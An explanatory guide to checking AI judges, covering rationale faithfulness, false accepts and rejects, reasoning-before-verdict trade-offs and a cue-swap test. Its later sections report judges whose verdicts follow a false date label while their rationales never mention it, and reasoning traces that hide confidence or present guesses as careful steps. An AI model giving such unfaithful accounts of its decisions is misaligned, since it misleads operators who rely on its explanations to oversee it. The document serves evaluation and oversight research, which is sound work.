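# Checking the rationales that AI judges give for their verdicts

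## What an AI judge's rationale is and what can be checked about it

An AI judge is an AI model that grades the output of other AI models. The person running it supplies a question, one or two answers, and instructions about what counts as a good answer. The judge returns a verdict, which may be a score, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers. Most judges also write a rationale, usually a few sentences giving reasons for the verdict.

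A program usually extracts the verdict from the judge's output and stores the rest, which people rarely read. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small judge models, looks for "correct" or "incorrect" in a box, then in bold, then in looser patterns, and keeps the last match if it finds several. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, a survey by Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), reports that researchers compare judges' output with human labels and seldom examine the judgments further.

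The practice took its present form when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade chatbots on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 2023). Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, and the humans agreed with each other on 81%. Zheng and colleagues named two advantages of such judges: they scale, and they are explainable, because they write reasons that a person can read. The agreement figures measure how often verdicts matched, but not whether GPT-4 reached its verdicts for the reasons it wrote.

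The same paper describes the two usual formats. A single-answer judge scores one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10. A pairwise judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pairwise judging takes many comparisons when there are many models to rank, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer scoring takes fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences between two answers, and the scores may shift when the operator changes the judge model.

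On benchmarks, a judge's verdicts become the score of the model under test. Developers also train models on them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) notes that methods that learn from AI feedback use pairwise choices. Single scores suit uses that need an absolute number, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists reward modelling and rubric-based grading among these. Operators of deployed systems use judges to evaluate live output. In the monitoring system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), a model gives each sampled item a label, a rationale and a confidence value. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed teams about their AI agents and found that 52% used a judge and 74% had people check the output.

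Some automatic graders give no rationale. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that a reward model, which learns from preference data to output a number, usually gives no explanation. A prompted judge may not have to explain its verdict either. One of the judges in *JudgeBench* (2024) only has to indicate the answer it prefers.

### Four questions about one rationale

In an invented example, a shop accepts refund requests for 30 days after delivery. A customer whose parcel came on 3 March asks for the last day to request a refund, and the shop's chatbot answers 12 April. The correct date is 2 April. An AI judge is given the policy, the delivery date and the answer. It fails the answer and writes: "The policy allows 30 days from delivery on 3 March, so the last day is 2 April, not 12 April."

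There are four things to ask about this.

- Is the verdict right? Yes. A customer who trusted the answer could lose the refund.
- Are the statements in the rationale true? Yes, as the policy and a calendar confirm.
- Do they include the reasons that justify the verdict? Yes. The wrong date is why the answer deserves to fail.
- Did they move the verdict? Nothing in the text settles this.

Suppose the judge's input also contained a stray line from the shop's ticketing system, "drafted by trainee bot". The operator runs the judge twice more. It fails the answer when the date is corrected but the stray line is left in, and passes it when the date is wrong but the line is removed. So the stray line produced the original verdict, and the date had no effect. That verdict is still right, the rationale's statements are still true, and a careful grader would still give the same reason, but this judge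 will pass the next answer that has a wrong date and no stray line.

Other combinations are possible, and the table gives four invented versions. In each of them the judge has rightly failed the 12 April answer.

| Rationale | What the reruns show | Statements true? | Justifying reasons included? | Moved the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The last day is 2 April, not 12 April." | Correcting the date turns the fail into a pass | Yes | Yes | Yes |
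| "The last day is 2 April, not 12 April." | Only deleting the trainee line turns the fail into a pass | Yes | Yes | No |
| "The answer does not greet the customer by name." | Only deleting the trainee line turns the fail into a pass | Yes | No | No |
| "The policy allows 14 days, so the last day is 17 March." | The judge passes 17 March and fails 2 April | No | No | Yes |

The rationale in the version with the 14-day policy is false, but it is an accurate account of what led the judge to its verdict. Researchers call this property faithfulness. An operator who read the rationale would learn that this judge will fail every correct answer about refund dates.

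The questions also need different materials. Checking the verdict requires a correct answer, and checking the statements requires the source documents. Checking the reasons requires reference reasons, which are the reasons a trusted source gives for the correct verdict. A correct verdict whose rationale misses them is a case of "spurious correctness". *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a looser version of this check, in which a second model looks only at correct verdicts and credits a rationale if it names a specific, substantive difference between the two answers. A rationale such as "Answer A is more accurate" gets no credit. Checking faithfulness requires rerunning the judge on altered input, for example with an added cue (irrelevant information such as a false author label), to see whether the verdict changes.

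*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses an auditor prompt to check whether a judge's explanation logically supports its verdict. This is a consistency check, which is easy to mistake for one of the checks above. It would catch a rationale that praises an answer and then fails it. It would probably miss the problem with the 14-day rationale, because 12 April would be wrong if the policy were 14 days.

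Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, ran an experiment similar to the refund case. They gave judges answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which a newer standard had replaced before the date in question. They counted a catch only if the judge named the document and gave "replaced" as the reason. A judge that rejected the answer for another reason, such as a content error, got no credit. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, plus a line from a record of replacements. By this measure, the judges caught all or nearly all of the outdated citations when the record was correct.

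Shah and colleagues also ran the judges with half the links missing from the record, so that it listed some replaced documents as still in force. Of the 24 affected answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 when it had the two texts and no record, but only 1 with the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9. The judges' correct findings with the intact record therefore couldn't show that they had compared the documents, and reading those findings would not have revealed that the judges followed the record. The test used one collection of documents and a few judges that newer models have since overtaken, and Shah and colleagues say they cannot explain why the judges followed the record.

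### Before the verdict, after it, or out of sight

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token can depend only on the text before it. If the verdict comes before the rationale, the rationale cannot have influenced the verdict. It may still accurately describe what did, just as a person can explain a decision after making it.

Early judges often gave the verdict before the rationale. In *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) criticised a popular template that asked for two scores on the first line and an explanation below, and they reversed the order. Textbook templates now tend to ask for the reasoning first, as the scoring prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does. Some prompts still ask for the verdict first. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Ghahroodi and colleagues, 2026) tested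 whether judges mention the cues that sway them, using a prompt that listed the chosen answer before the reason.

A rationale written after the verdict can't affect it, but the request for one can, because the request comes before the verdict in the prompt. In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, Chiang and Lee (2023) had that year's ChatGPT rate the coherence of summaries. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.34 when it wrote only a number, and at 0.56 when it followed the number with an explanation. Chiang and Lee guess that a model that has to explain its rating tends to choose one that is easy to explain.

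A rationale written before the verdict can influence it but does not necessarily do so. Zheng and colleagues reproduce a judgment in which GPT-4 compared two answers, $115 and $295, to a question about the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. The correct total is $280. The prompt told GPT-4 to explain first and give its verdict last, but the explanation opened by declaring the $295 answer correct. It then listed $100, $90 and $90 and added them up to $295. When GPT-4 was given only the question, it answered $280. In the judgment, it stated its decision before doing the arithmetic, and the arithmetic came out to match.

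The sentence to check is therefore the one where the text first commits to a side, which may come well before the verdict field. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to detect a judge's uncertainty from the probabilities of the verdict token. It failed because the model had already committed to a side in the reasoning field, and the verdict token merely copied it.

The decision may come even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to predict whether the model would call a tool. In some cases it could do so before the model had written any reasoning. When they pushed the activations towards the opposite decision, the behaviour flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice. This evidence is indirect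 for AI judges because the models were deciding whether to call a tool, not grading answers.

Many current models also produce a reasoning trace, a longer working text that comes before the visible reply and that the provider often hides or shows only as a summary. If a judge produces one, the order of the rationale and verdict in the reply matters less, because the trace may already contain the verdict. A rationale placed before the verdict would then still be an explanation after the fact. The trace and the rationale can also disagree. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) includes a check for one such case, where a model guesses in its trace and then presents the guess as the result of careful steps. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes planting a hint in the trace, asking the model about the resulting omission in its answer, and sorting the replies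 into disclosures, fabrications and evasions.

Where a provider allows it, reading the trace itself gets closer to the decision, but the trace can also omit relevant information. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) documents models that keep writing out their reasoning without disclosing that they are already confident of the answer.

### False accepts, false rejects and rare faults

A judge errs when it passes a bad answer (a false accept) or fails a good one (a false reject). Accuracy counts both errors together, so it is a poor guide when bad answers are rare. The invented counts below are for 1,000 answers, of which 50 (5%) are bad.

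| | A judge that passes everything | A judge with 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers failed | 0 | 30 |
| Bad answers passed (false accepts) | 50 | 20 |
| Good answers failed (false rejects) | 0 | 80 |
| Good answers passed | 950 | 870 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 90% |
| Share of failing verdicts that are right | no failing verdicts | 27% |

The useless judge has the higher accuracy. The other one catches 60% of the bad answers, but 80 of the 110 answers it fails are good. Someone who reads only its rationales for failing answers will mostly read complaints about good ones. They will also miss all 20 bad answers it passed, because the rationales for those are among its 890 passes.

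This judge also gets the total wrong, reporting 11% of answers as bad, more than twice the true share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* approximates the relative error as *f*/*θ* − (1 − *r* + *f*), where *θ* is the true share of bad items, *f* the share of good items that the judge fails, and *r* the share of bad items that it catches. Here *f* is about 0.084, so the relative error is 1.68 − 0.48 = 1.20, which means the reported share is 120% too high. Nearly all of the excess comes from good answers that the judge fails.

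An operator who knows both error rates can correct the total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical-style screening statistics:

true pass rate = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Here *p* is the judge's reported pass rate, *q*₀ is the share of bad answers it fails, and *q*₁ is the share of good answers it passes. For the judge in the table, the formula gives (0.89 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.916 − 1), which recovers the 95%. In practice, *q*₀ and *q*₁ have to be estimated from a sample that people have labelled, and the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate. The correction also doesn't change individual verdicts, so the same 20 bad answers still pass.

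Real judges show the same pattern. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two judges on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% were violations. The first judge had 90% accuracy and caught 57% of the violations, and 41% of its flags were right. The second had 85% accuracy but caught 76% of the violations, and 32% of its flags were right. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations caught and the share of good items passed, because it doesn't depend on how rare violations are. It ranks the second judge higher, at 0.81 against 0.75. A judge that passes everything would score 0.5.

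Balanced accuracy weights the two error rates equally, which an operator may not want. In *D3-Gym* (2026), a GPT-5.2 judge filtered task outputs for a collection of scientific computing tasks. It agreed with a human on 48 of 52, and all four disagreements were false rejects. The builders were content with this because losing a few good tasks did little harm, whereas a bad task would have stayed in the collection. The shop with the refund policy might weigh the errors differently if every failed answer goes to a member of staff, since each false reject then takes up staff time and each false accept sends a customer the wrong date.

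## Deciding whether the judge should reason before its verdict

An operator can ask a judge for a direct verdict, or have it write a rationale or a reasoning trace first. Reasoned verdicts cost more and take longer, and published tests give conflicting results on whether they are more accurate. Much of the conflict comes from differences in the task (some judges chose between two answers, others scored one answer at a time) and in how researchers read the verdict from the output.

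### Choosing between two answers

Reasoning first clearly improves small open models' ability to pick the better of two answers. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, running each with its reasoning trace on and off. They used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners, and showed the judges every pair in both orders.

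Reasoning raised the 4B model's average accuracy across RewardBench's four categories from 79.1% to 89.7%. The two smaller models also gained about 10 points. The smallest was still a poor judge, because it scored below the 50% expected from random guessing on both hard chat and safety, with or without reasoning.

Jayarao and colleagues also counted the items that only one of the two modes got right. The last column of the table follows from their counts.

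| Category | Only the direct verdict right | Only the reasoned verdict right | Direct errors that reasoning corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 1.8% | 2.7% | 56% |
| Hard chat | 4.0% | 22.5% | 57% |
| Safety | 2.7% | 6.2% | 39% |
| Maths and code | 1.7% | 16.6% | 90% |

On ordinary chat, the direct judge was already right about 95% of the time, so reasoning had little to correct. On safety, reasoning changed verdicts from right to wrong nearly half as often as from wrong to right.

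Reasoning also made the verdicts more consistent. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, the 4B judge kept its verdict on 91% of pairs with reasoning and 83% without. The accuracy gain also appeared in 23 languages other than English, where average accuracy rose from 75.6% to 84.5%.

Reasoning before the verdict took only 1.82 times the computation of a direct verdict, but that figure includes reading the question and both answers, which takes the same amount in either mode. The paper's estimates for the 4B model imply an increase of 3.6 to 7.3 times, depending on the category, if one counts only the text the judge writes.

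In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3 judges on three benchmarks of answer pairs, including RewardBench and JudgeBench, and found that judges used more tokens when they reasoned before the verdict.

| Judge | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, reasoned | Token cost of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 70.0% | 78.4% | about 19 times |
| Qwen3 4B | 82.0% | 86.5% | about 6 times |
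| Qwen3 8B | 82.2% | 87.9% | about 6 times |

The smallest judge gained most, though the 8B judge gained slightly more than the 4B one. The "direct" judge in this test still wrote a short explanation before its verdict, because the prompt asked for one. So the table compares a short rationale with a long trace and doesn't measure the effect of writing nothing before the verdict.

The gains were largest in mathematics and coding. They were small on safety and factual knowledge, where reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. Zhang and colleagues looked at individual cases to see why. In one JudgeBench item, the task was to find how many times 7 divides the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 50. The direct judge chose the answer with the more detailed explanation, which miscounted the contribution of 49. The reasoning judge counted seven multiples of 7, added one for the second factor of 7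 in 49 to get 8, and chose the other answer.

In another case, the direct judge correctly answered a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration. The reasoning judge drifted into side issues, such as which arm the examiner should test, and chose the wrong answer. Reasoning seems to help when there is something to work out, but it can do harm when it mostly adds irrelevant considerations.

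### Scoring one answer at a time

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found the opposite for judges that score each answer separately. The judges were GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all from 2024. Each judge gave each answer a score from 1 to 9, and the answer with the higher score won.

Before a model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every possible score. A program can use the most likely score, which is the one that appears in the text, or the mean of all the scores weighted by their probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested both methods with and without a brief explanation before the score. Removing the explanation raised accuracy on RewardBench by 6.5 points on average with the mean and by 1.4 points with the most likely score.

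The small models account for nearly all of this. With the mean, they gained 6.6 to 10.6 points from dropping the explanation. GPT-4o gained 0.6 points with the mean and lost 1.1 with the most likely score.

Making a judge explain first can hide a small difference between two answers, as an invented example shows. Suppose a judge that scores without explaining gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8. It gives answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the means are 7.4 and 6.6, so A wins if the means are compared. Now suppose the judge has to explain first. It writes that A is clear and mostly complete, and it writes much the same about B. A 7 is then nearly certain for both answers, and taking the mean can't recover the difference because the probabilities no longer reflect it.

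When a judge writes an explanation before scoring an answer, the spread of scores it might give narrows, because the explanation commits it to one account of the answer and the score follows from that account. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the standard deviation of GPT-4o's score for a RewardBench answer averaged about 0.8 points on the nine-point scale without an explanation and about 0.3 with one.

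When GPT-4o gave no explanation, its most likely scores for the two answers tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs. On those pairs, comparing the mean scores gave the right answer 72% of the time. A tie counts as half right, so breaking the ties this way adds 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 points. That accounts for nearly all of the mean's 4-point advantage over the most likely score.

Narrowing probably isn't the only cause, because the small models' most likely scores also improved a little without the explanation, and the most likely score doesn't depend on the spread.

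These results conflict less with the Qwen3 results than they seem to. Wang, Zhang and Choi also had judges name the better of two answers, as the Qwen3 judges did, and the explanation helped the small models on that task. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely choice was right on 68.9% of RewardBench pairs with an explanation and 58.9% without, about the same gain as Jayarao and colleagues found. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two answers demands more of a model, so a weak judge gains more from writing out its reasoning than it loses from the reduced spread. GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the test, did slightly better without the explanation on the same task.

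Reasoning therefore helps a judge more when it picks between two answers than when it scores a single answer, at least if the operator can use the mean score computed from token probabilities. Some providers don't give access to those probabilities, which removes most of the case for scoring without reasoning first. The scoring results also come from models that wrote a brief explanation, and a current model with a long reasoning trace may behave differently.

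### How much reasoning to buy

Many current models have a setting for reasoning effort, so the choice is no longer just whether to turn reasoning on. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested three sizes of GPT-5.6 judge at six effort settings in *OSWorld-Pro*, a benchmark for AI agents that operate a computer. The judge reads the record of a whole task, which can include hundreds of screenshots. For each step, it decides which subgoal the step was aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

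The table gives the judges' agreement with human labels, averaged over the four decisions (100 is perfect), and the cost of judging the whole set. Sol is the largest model and Luna the smallest.

| Reasoning effort | Sol | Terra | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 ($189) | 77.2 ($95) | 71.0 ($10) |
| Low | 78.4 ($193) | 75.6 ($98) | 70.6 ($10) |
| Medium | 80.1 ($199) | 76.2 ($99) | 71.3 ($10) |
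| High | 81.5 ($206) | 77.1 ($103) | 72.9 ($11) |
| Extra high | 82.0 ($220) | 79.3 ($115) | 74.5 ($13) |
| Maximum | 82.0 ($250) | 80.9 ($155) | 75.7 ($15) |

Reasoning seems to hurt Terra's performance if "none" is compared only with "medium", but to help if "none" is compared only with "maximum". The researchers suspect that a low setting cuts the reasoning off before it is finished.

Reasoning added relatively little to the cost here because the inputs were so long. Each task had about 145,000 input tokens, and Sol wrote only about 12,000 tokens even at maximum effort, so going from no reasoning to the maximum raised the cost by 32%. The multiples of 6 and 19 for the Qwen3 judges come from much shorter inputs. Raising a smaller model's effort can also be better value than using a bigger model. Terra at maximum effort scored slightly higher than Sol at medium and cost 22% less.

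Sol got worse at one decision as its reasoning effort rose from none to maximum, which the averages do not show. Its agreement with people on whether a step had completed its subgoal rose from 67.8 to 94.3, but its agreement on whether the subgoal was feasible fell from 67.5 to 61.9. People marked 15.3% of cases as infeasible, while Sol marked 9.7% with no reasoning and 5.1% at maximum effort. Sol did not find impossible tasks well at either setting, but an operator who relied on it for this would do better with reasoning switched off.

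Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that reasoning effort had almost no effect on accuracy. They had ten recent reasoning models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, mark 600 answers to very hard exam questions as correct or incorrect. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and it differed by 0.1 points between low and medium effort.

That figure is limited evidence, for three reasons. The judges were given the correct answer, so their task was mostly matching, which probably needs little reasoning. For 553 of the 600 items, the "true" label was the verdict on which at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed, which pushes all the accuracies up and closer together. There was also no condition without reasoning.

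The most useful result may be the one for the 47 items on which the set-ups disagreed more. Changing only the reasoning effort flipped 13.5% of verdicts on these items but moved accuracy by just 0.3 points, so the extra reasoning made verdicts worse about as often as it made them better. The wording of the prompt had a clearer effect. False accepts made up 81% of the judges' errors with a minimal prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one.

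### Structured reasoning, references and split rubrics

How a judge structures its reasoning may matter as much as how long it reasons. *Rethinking LLM Judges* reports tests on two sets of human-graded solutions to competition mathematics problems. Free-form reasoning had no significant effect on agreement with the human grades and often made the judges less consistent. Reasoning that followed a set structure often improved agreement, especially for models built to reason, such as DeepSeek-R1.

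This seems to conflict with *Reasoning Is Not Free*, in which mathematics showed some of the largest gains, but the tasks are different. If one of two answers has the wrong total, a judge can identify it by working out the total. Grading a written solution means deciding how much credit a partly correct argument deserves, and a judge can reason about that at length without getting closer to the human grade.

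The most reliable method in *Rethinking LLM Judges* was to have the judge compare the student's solution with a reference answer in a single prompt. This method ranked in the top three for all five models and first for three of them. More complex pipelines, including one in which models debate the grade, did worse than simpler methods.

References and rubrics helped direct judges in the RewardBench tests too. Jayarao and colleagues gave the 4B judge a reference answer written by a stronger model, which raised its accuracy on maths and code from 77.1% to 85.7% without any reasoning. Reasoning alone reached 96.1%. On safety a written rubric won. The direct judge scored 84.2%, reasoning brought it to 87.7%, and a rubric without reasoning brought it to 95.3%, for about a quarter more computation. Safety verdicts depend on a policy, and a judge that has not seen the policy can't work it out by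 thinking for longer. (The rubric did not help the 0.6B model, whose safety score fell from 47.8% to 44.0%.)

A further option is to split the rubric into parts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report by Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), tested this on work that experts had graded. In the simplest method, the judge saw the whole rubric and gave one score. In the decomposed method, another model first turned the rubric into a tree of criteria and subcriteria, and a program tuned the weight of each one on artificial examples.

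The decomposed method did worse for all five judge models on both datasets where the researchers tried it. On student essays, GPT-4o's average error was 12% of the scale with the single rubric and 16% with the decomposed one. On a set of responses to harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 10% to 24%.

This does not show that splitting is always bad. Dev and colleagues suspect that the weights fitted the artificial examples too closely, and a decomposed rubric with sensible weights set by hand might do better. They also tried a simpler kind of splitting on 48 biology answers, where the judge checked one required item at a time and the program added up the results. The three smaller models did better this way, with Claude 3.5 Haiku's error falling from 26% to 16%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. Most of these differences were within the margin of error. Dev and colleagues used older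 models as judges, and they left out reasoning models because of their cost and because their output is harder to reproduce.

### Reasoning only on the doubtful items

If reasoning helps on some items and makes no difference on the rest, the operator can request it selectively. Suppose a direct verdict takes 1 unit of compute and a reasoned one takes 10. The judge gives a direct verdict on every item, and the operator then requests a reasoned verdict on the 20% where the judge was least certain. The average is 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3 units per item.

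Suppose also that direct verdicts are wrong on 15% of items, and that 9 of those 15 percentage points lie in the least certain fifth. The judge is then wrong on 45% of that fifth, not much better than guessing. If reasoning removes two thirds of those errors, 3 points remain. The other 6 points, where the judge was confident and wrong, stay the same, so the new error rate is 3 + 6 = 9%.

| Policy (invented figures) | Cost per item | Error rate |
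|---|---|---|
| Direct verdicts only | 1 | 15% |
| Reasoning on a random fifth | 3 | 13% |
| Reasoning on the least certain fifth | 3 | 9% |
| Reasoning on everything | 10 | 5% |

The last row assumes that reasoning removes two thirds of errors everywhere and never spoils a correct verdict. Even so, reasoning on every item is an inefficient way to remove the last few errors. Over 100 items, routing uses 200 extra units and prevents 6 errors, or about 33 units per error. Reasoning on everything uses another 700 units and prevents 4 more errors, or 175 units per error. The assumption is also generous, because reasoning spoiled nearly 7% of the direct judge's correct verdicts in the hard chat category above. If it spoiled 5% of the correct verdicts among the confident four fifths in this example, it would add 3.7 errors, nearly cancelling the 4 that the extra 700 units prevent.

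This scheme needs a measure of certainty, which the spread of a direct verdict can provide. The operator can use the probability of the chosen verdict or the gap between two mean scores. If the provider doesn't expose probabilities, the operator can ask twice with the answers in opposite orders, but this test is cruder and doubles the number of direct calls.

Asking the judge whether it needs to reason does not seem to work. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the three Qwen3 judges, and each answered yes on more than 99% of items.

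Their own router is a small separate model that looks at the question and the two answers and picks a mode before the judge starts. It learns from items on which both modes have already run. Training looks for the rule that does best on

maximise E[*r*(*z*, *a*)] subject to E[*c*(*z*, *a*)] ≤ *C*

Here *z* is the item and *a* is the mode. The reward *r* is 1 if the verdict in that mode is right and 0 if wrong. The mode's cost relative to a direct verdict is *c*, and *C* is the budget per item.

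One test used Llama-3.1-8B as the direct judge and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's output as the reasoning judge. Always using the direct judge gave 67.3% accuracy at a cost of 1, and always reasoning gave 79.9% at a cost of 4.1. The router reached 79.4% at a cost of 2.05, while choosing at random which items to reason about reached only 73.0% at a cost of 2.4. With a budget of 3, the router reached 80.9%, better than always reasoning, because it could avoid reasoning on some of the items where reasoning does harm.

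A router can perform badly on items unlike those it was trained on. In the datasets that Zhang and colleagues used, reasoning cost 3.4 times as much as a direct verdict on one set of pairs and 11.2 times as much on another, so a router trained on the first set may exceed its budget on the second. To guard against this, they give more weight in training to items with a high cost or a low reward. For cost, the weight of item *i* is proportional to exp((*cᵢ* − *c̄*)/*τ*), where *c̄* is the average cost and a smaller *τ* puts more weight on high-cost items. In their test, the router trained this way stayed within budget on unfamiliar items but was less accurate than the others.

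*Mixture of Graders* applies routing to the grading of competition mathematics, choosing among 13 grading strategies. A trained router that saw only the problem and the reference answer cut the squared error of the grades by up to 27.8% compared with the best fixed strategy. In hindsight, the best strategy for a given problem differed from the best overall strategy in 76% of cases, but this is weaker evidence for routing. If all 13 strategies were equally good and differed only by luck, the two would differ in 12 cases out of 13, or 92%.

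### Running the comparison on labelled items

Whether the judge should reason before its verdict depends on the task, the judge and the price, so an operator with a few hundred labelled items should test this directly. The following procedure uses methods from the studies above.

1. Draw the items from real use and make sure they include enough bad answers to measure false accepts. Set half of them aside.
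2. Run the same judge on every item in each mode, with the same instructions and the same scale. *SLMJury* capped direct verdicts at 10 tokens and reasoned ones at 8,192. Some models can't skip their reasoning, and in that study they used up the 10 tokens before reaching a verdict. For those, compare effort settings instead, and include the highest one.
3. For pairwise verdicts, show each pair in both orders. For scores, save the probabilities if the provider offers them, and compute the mean as well as the likeliest score.
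4. Add a direct judge with a better rubric or a reference answer. It is a cheap rival to reasoning and sometimes beats it.
5. Run the reasoned mode twice. Reasoning models usually need some randomness in their sampling, so a few verdicts will change with no change in the settings. Differences between modes that are no larger than this mean little.
6. Count the items that reasoning fixed and the items that it broke, and keep false accepts apart from false rejects. Count missing verdicts as well. The smallest Qwen3 judge failed to give a readable verdict on 14% of maths and code items when it reasoned.
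7. Work out whether the gain is bigger than chance. If reasoning fixes *b* of *n* items and breaks *c*, the gain is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is roughly √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. In an invented test with 400 items, 40 fixed and 16 broken, the gain is 6 points with a standard error of 1.8, so the true gain is probably between 2 and 10 points.
8. Compare the actual bills, including the cost of input.
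9. Sort the items by how certain the direct verdict was, and see where the fixed and broken items fall. If the fixed ones cluster at the uncertain end, choose a cut-off there and check it on the half that was set aside. If they are spread evenly, routing by certainty won't help, and the choice is between reasoning on everything and reasoning on nothing.
10. Repeat the test after changing the judge model, or when the kind of item coming in has changed.

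## Testing whether the rationale reports what moved the verdict

The usual way to test a rationale's faithfulness is to add a cue, such as a false label on an answer, and see whether the verdict follows it and whether the rationale mentions it. Other methods change the judge's reasoning or the part of the input that the rationale cites.

### The cue-swap test

The test suits a judge that picks the better of two answers. The label should be irrelevant to quality and ideally of a kind that appears in the operator's real data, such as a model name or date stamp.

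1. Fix the question, the two answers, their order and the instructions, and run the judge without labels.
2. Attach a false label to each answer, for example that answer 1 dates from 2025 and answer 2 from 1950. Run the judge again.
3. Swap the labels, leave everything else alone, and run it a third time.
4. Repeat the same prompts with no change, to see how often the verdict flips at random.
5. Count the pairs where swapping the labels changed the verdict. Keep changes that followed the label (the judge chose the "2025" answer both times) apart from those that went against it.
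6. Read the rationales for the pairs that changed, and count those that give the label as a reason.

The repeats matter because models often give different verdicts on the same prompt. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) asked four models who was to blame in everyday moral disputes. On unchanged prompts, the verdict changed in 4% to 13% of cases. Trivial edits, such as a different location or time of day, changed 7.5% of verdicts, which is mostly what random variation would produce anyway. Retelling the same dispute from another point of view changed 24.3%, well above that level.

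Suppose an operator runs the test on 200 pairs (the numbers here are invented). Swapping the labels changes the verdict on 68 pairs, of which 59 follow the label and 9 go against it. Repeating the prompts unchanged flips 18 verdicts. Random flips should be equally likely to follow the label or go against it, so about 9 of the 59 should be random. Subtracting them leaves 50 pairs, or 25% of the 200, on which the label decided the verdict. The standard error, from the same formula as for comparing reasoning modes, is 3.7 points, so the true share is probably between 18% and 32%.

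The operator then finds 2 rationales that give the date as a reason. Reading all the rationales would therefore reveal 2 of the 50 affected verdicts, or 4%. If none of the other 398 rationales from the labelled runs mentions the date, a person who reads a random 40 of the 400 has a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the 2.

Counting mentions takes some judgment. A rationale gives a label as a reason when it includes a claim like "the newer answer is more current", but not when it merely repeats the label. Using a model to do the counting is risky. *BiasTrace* (2026) used a model to label whether reasoning traces acknowledged a bias. The model's agreement with people on this label and one other was only 0.30 to 0.46, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

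A rationale that mentions the label also doesn't show that the label affected the verdict. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how often models flag biases in their prompts, points out that an apparent acknowledgment may reflect general caution, and that telling caution from real acknowledgment would require matched trials without the bias.

### What judges did with a false date

Marioriyad and colleagues ran the swap on six judges, using 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from ELI5 and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. The labels were sentences placed after the two texts, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)."

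They report a "cue acknowledgment rate", which is the share of rationales that refer to the label, and a "verdict shift rate". They define the second as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but their tables give a net figure instead. If a judge picks answer 1 on 65 of 100 pairs when that answer is labeled "new" and on 35 when it is labeled "old", the net shift is 30 points. Random flips mostly cancel out in a net figure, but so do real effects that go in opposite directions on different pairs.

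| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: mentions | Stories: shift | Stories: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 37 points | 0% | 71 points | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |

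GPT-4o's verdicts on factual answers shifted by 30 points towards the "new" label, and none of its rationales mentioned the date. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is at least 9 points either way, but chance can't explain a shift this large.

Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales, yet its verdicts still shifted by 32 points, so mentioning the date did not stop it from affecting the verdicts. The 57% covers all rationales, including those for verdicts that the date did not change, so the rate among affected verdicts may differ. On stories, the judge's verdicts shifted nearly as much, but it mentioned the date in only 5% of its rationales.

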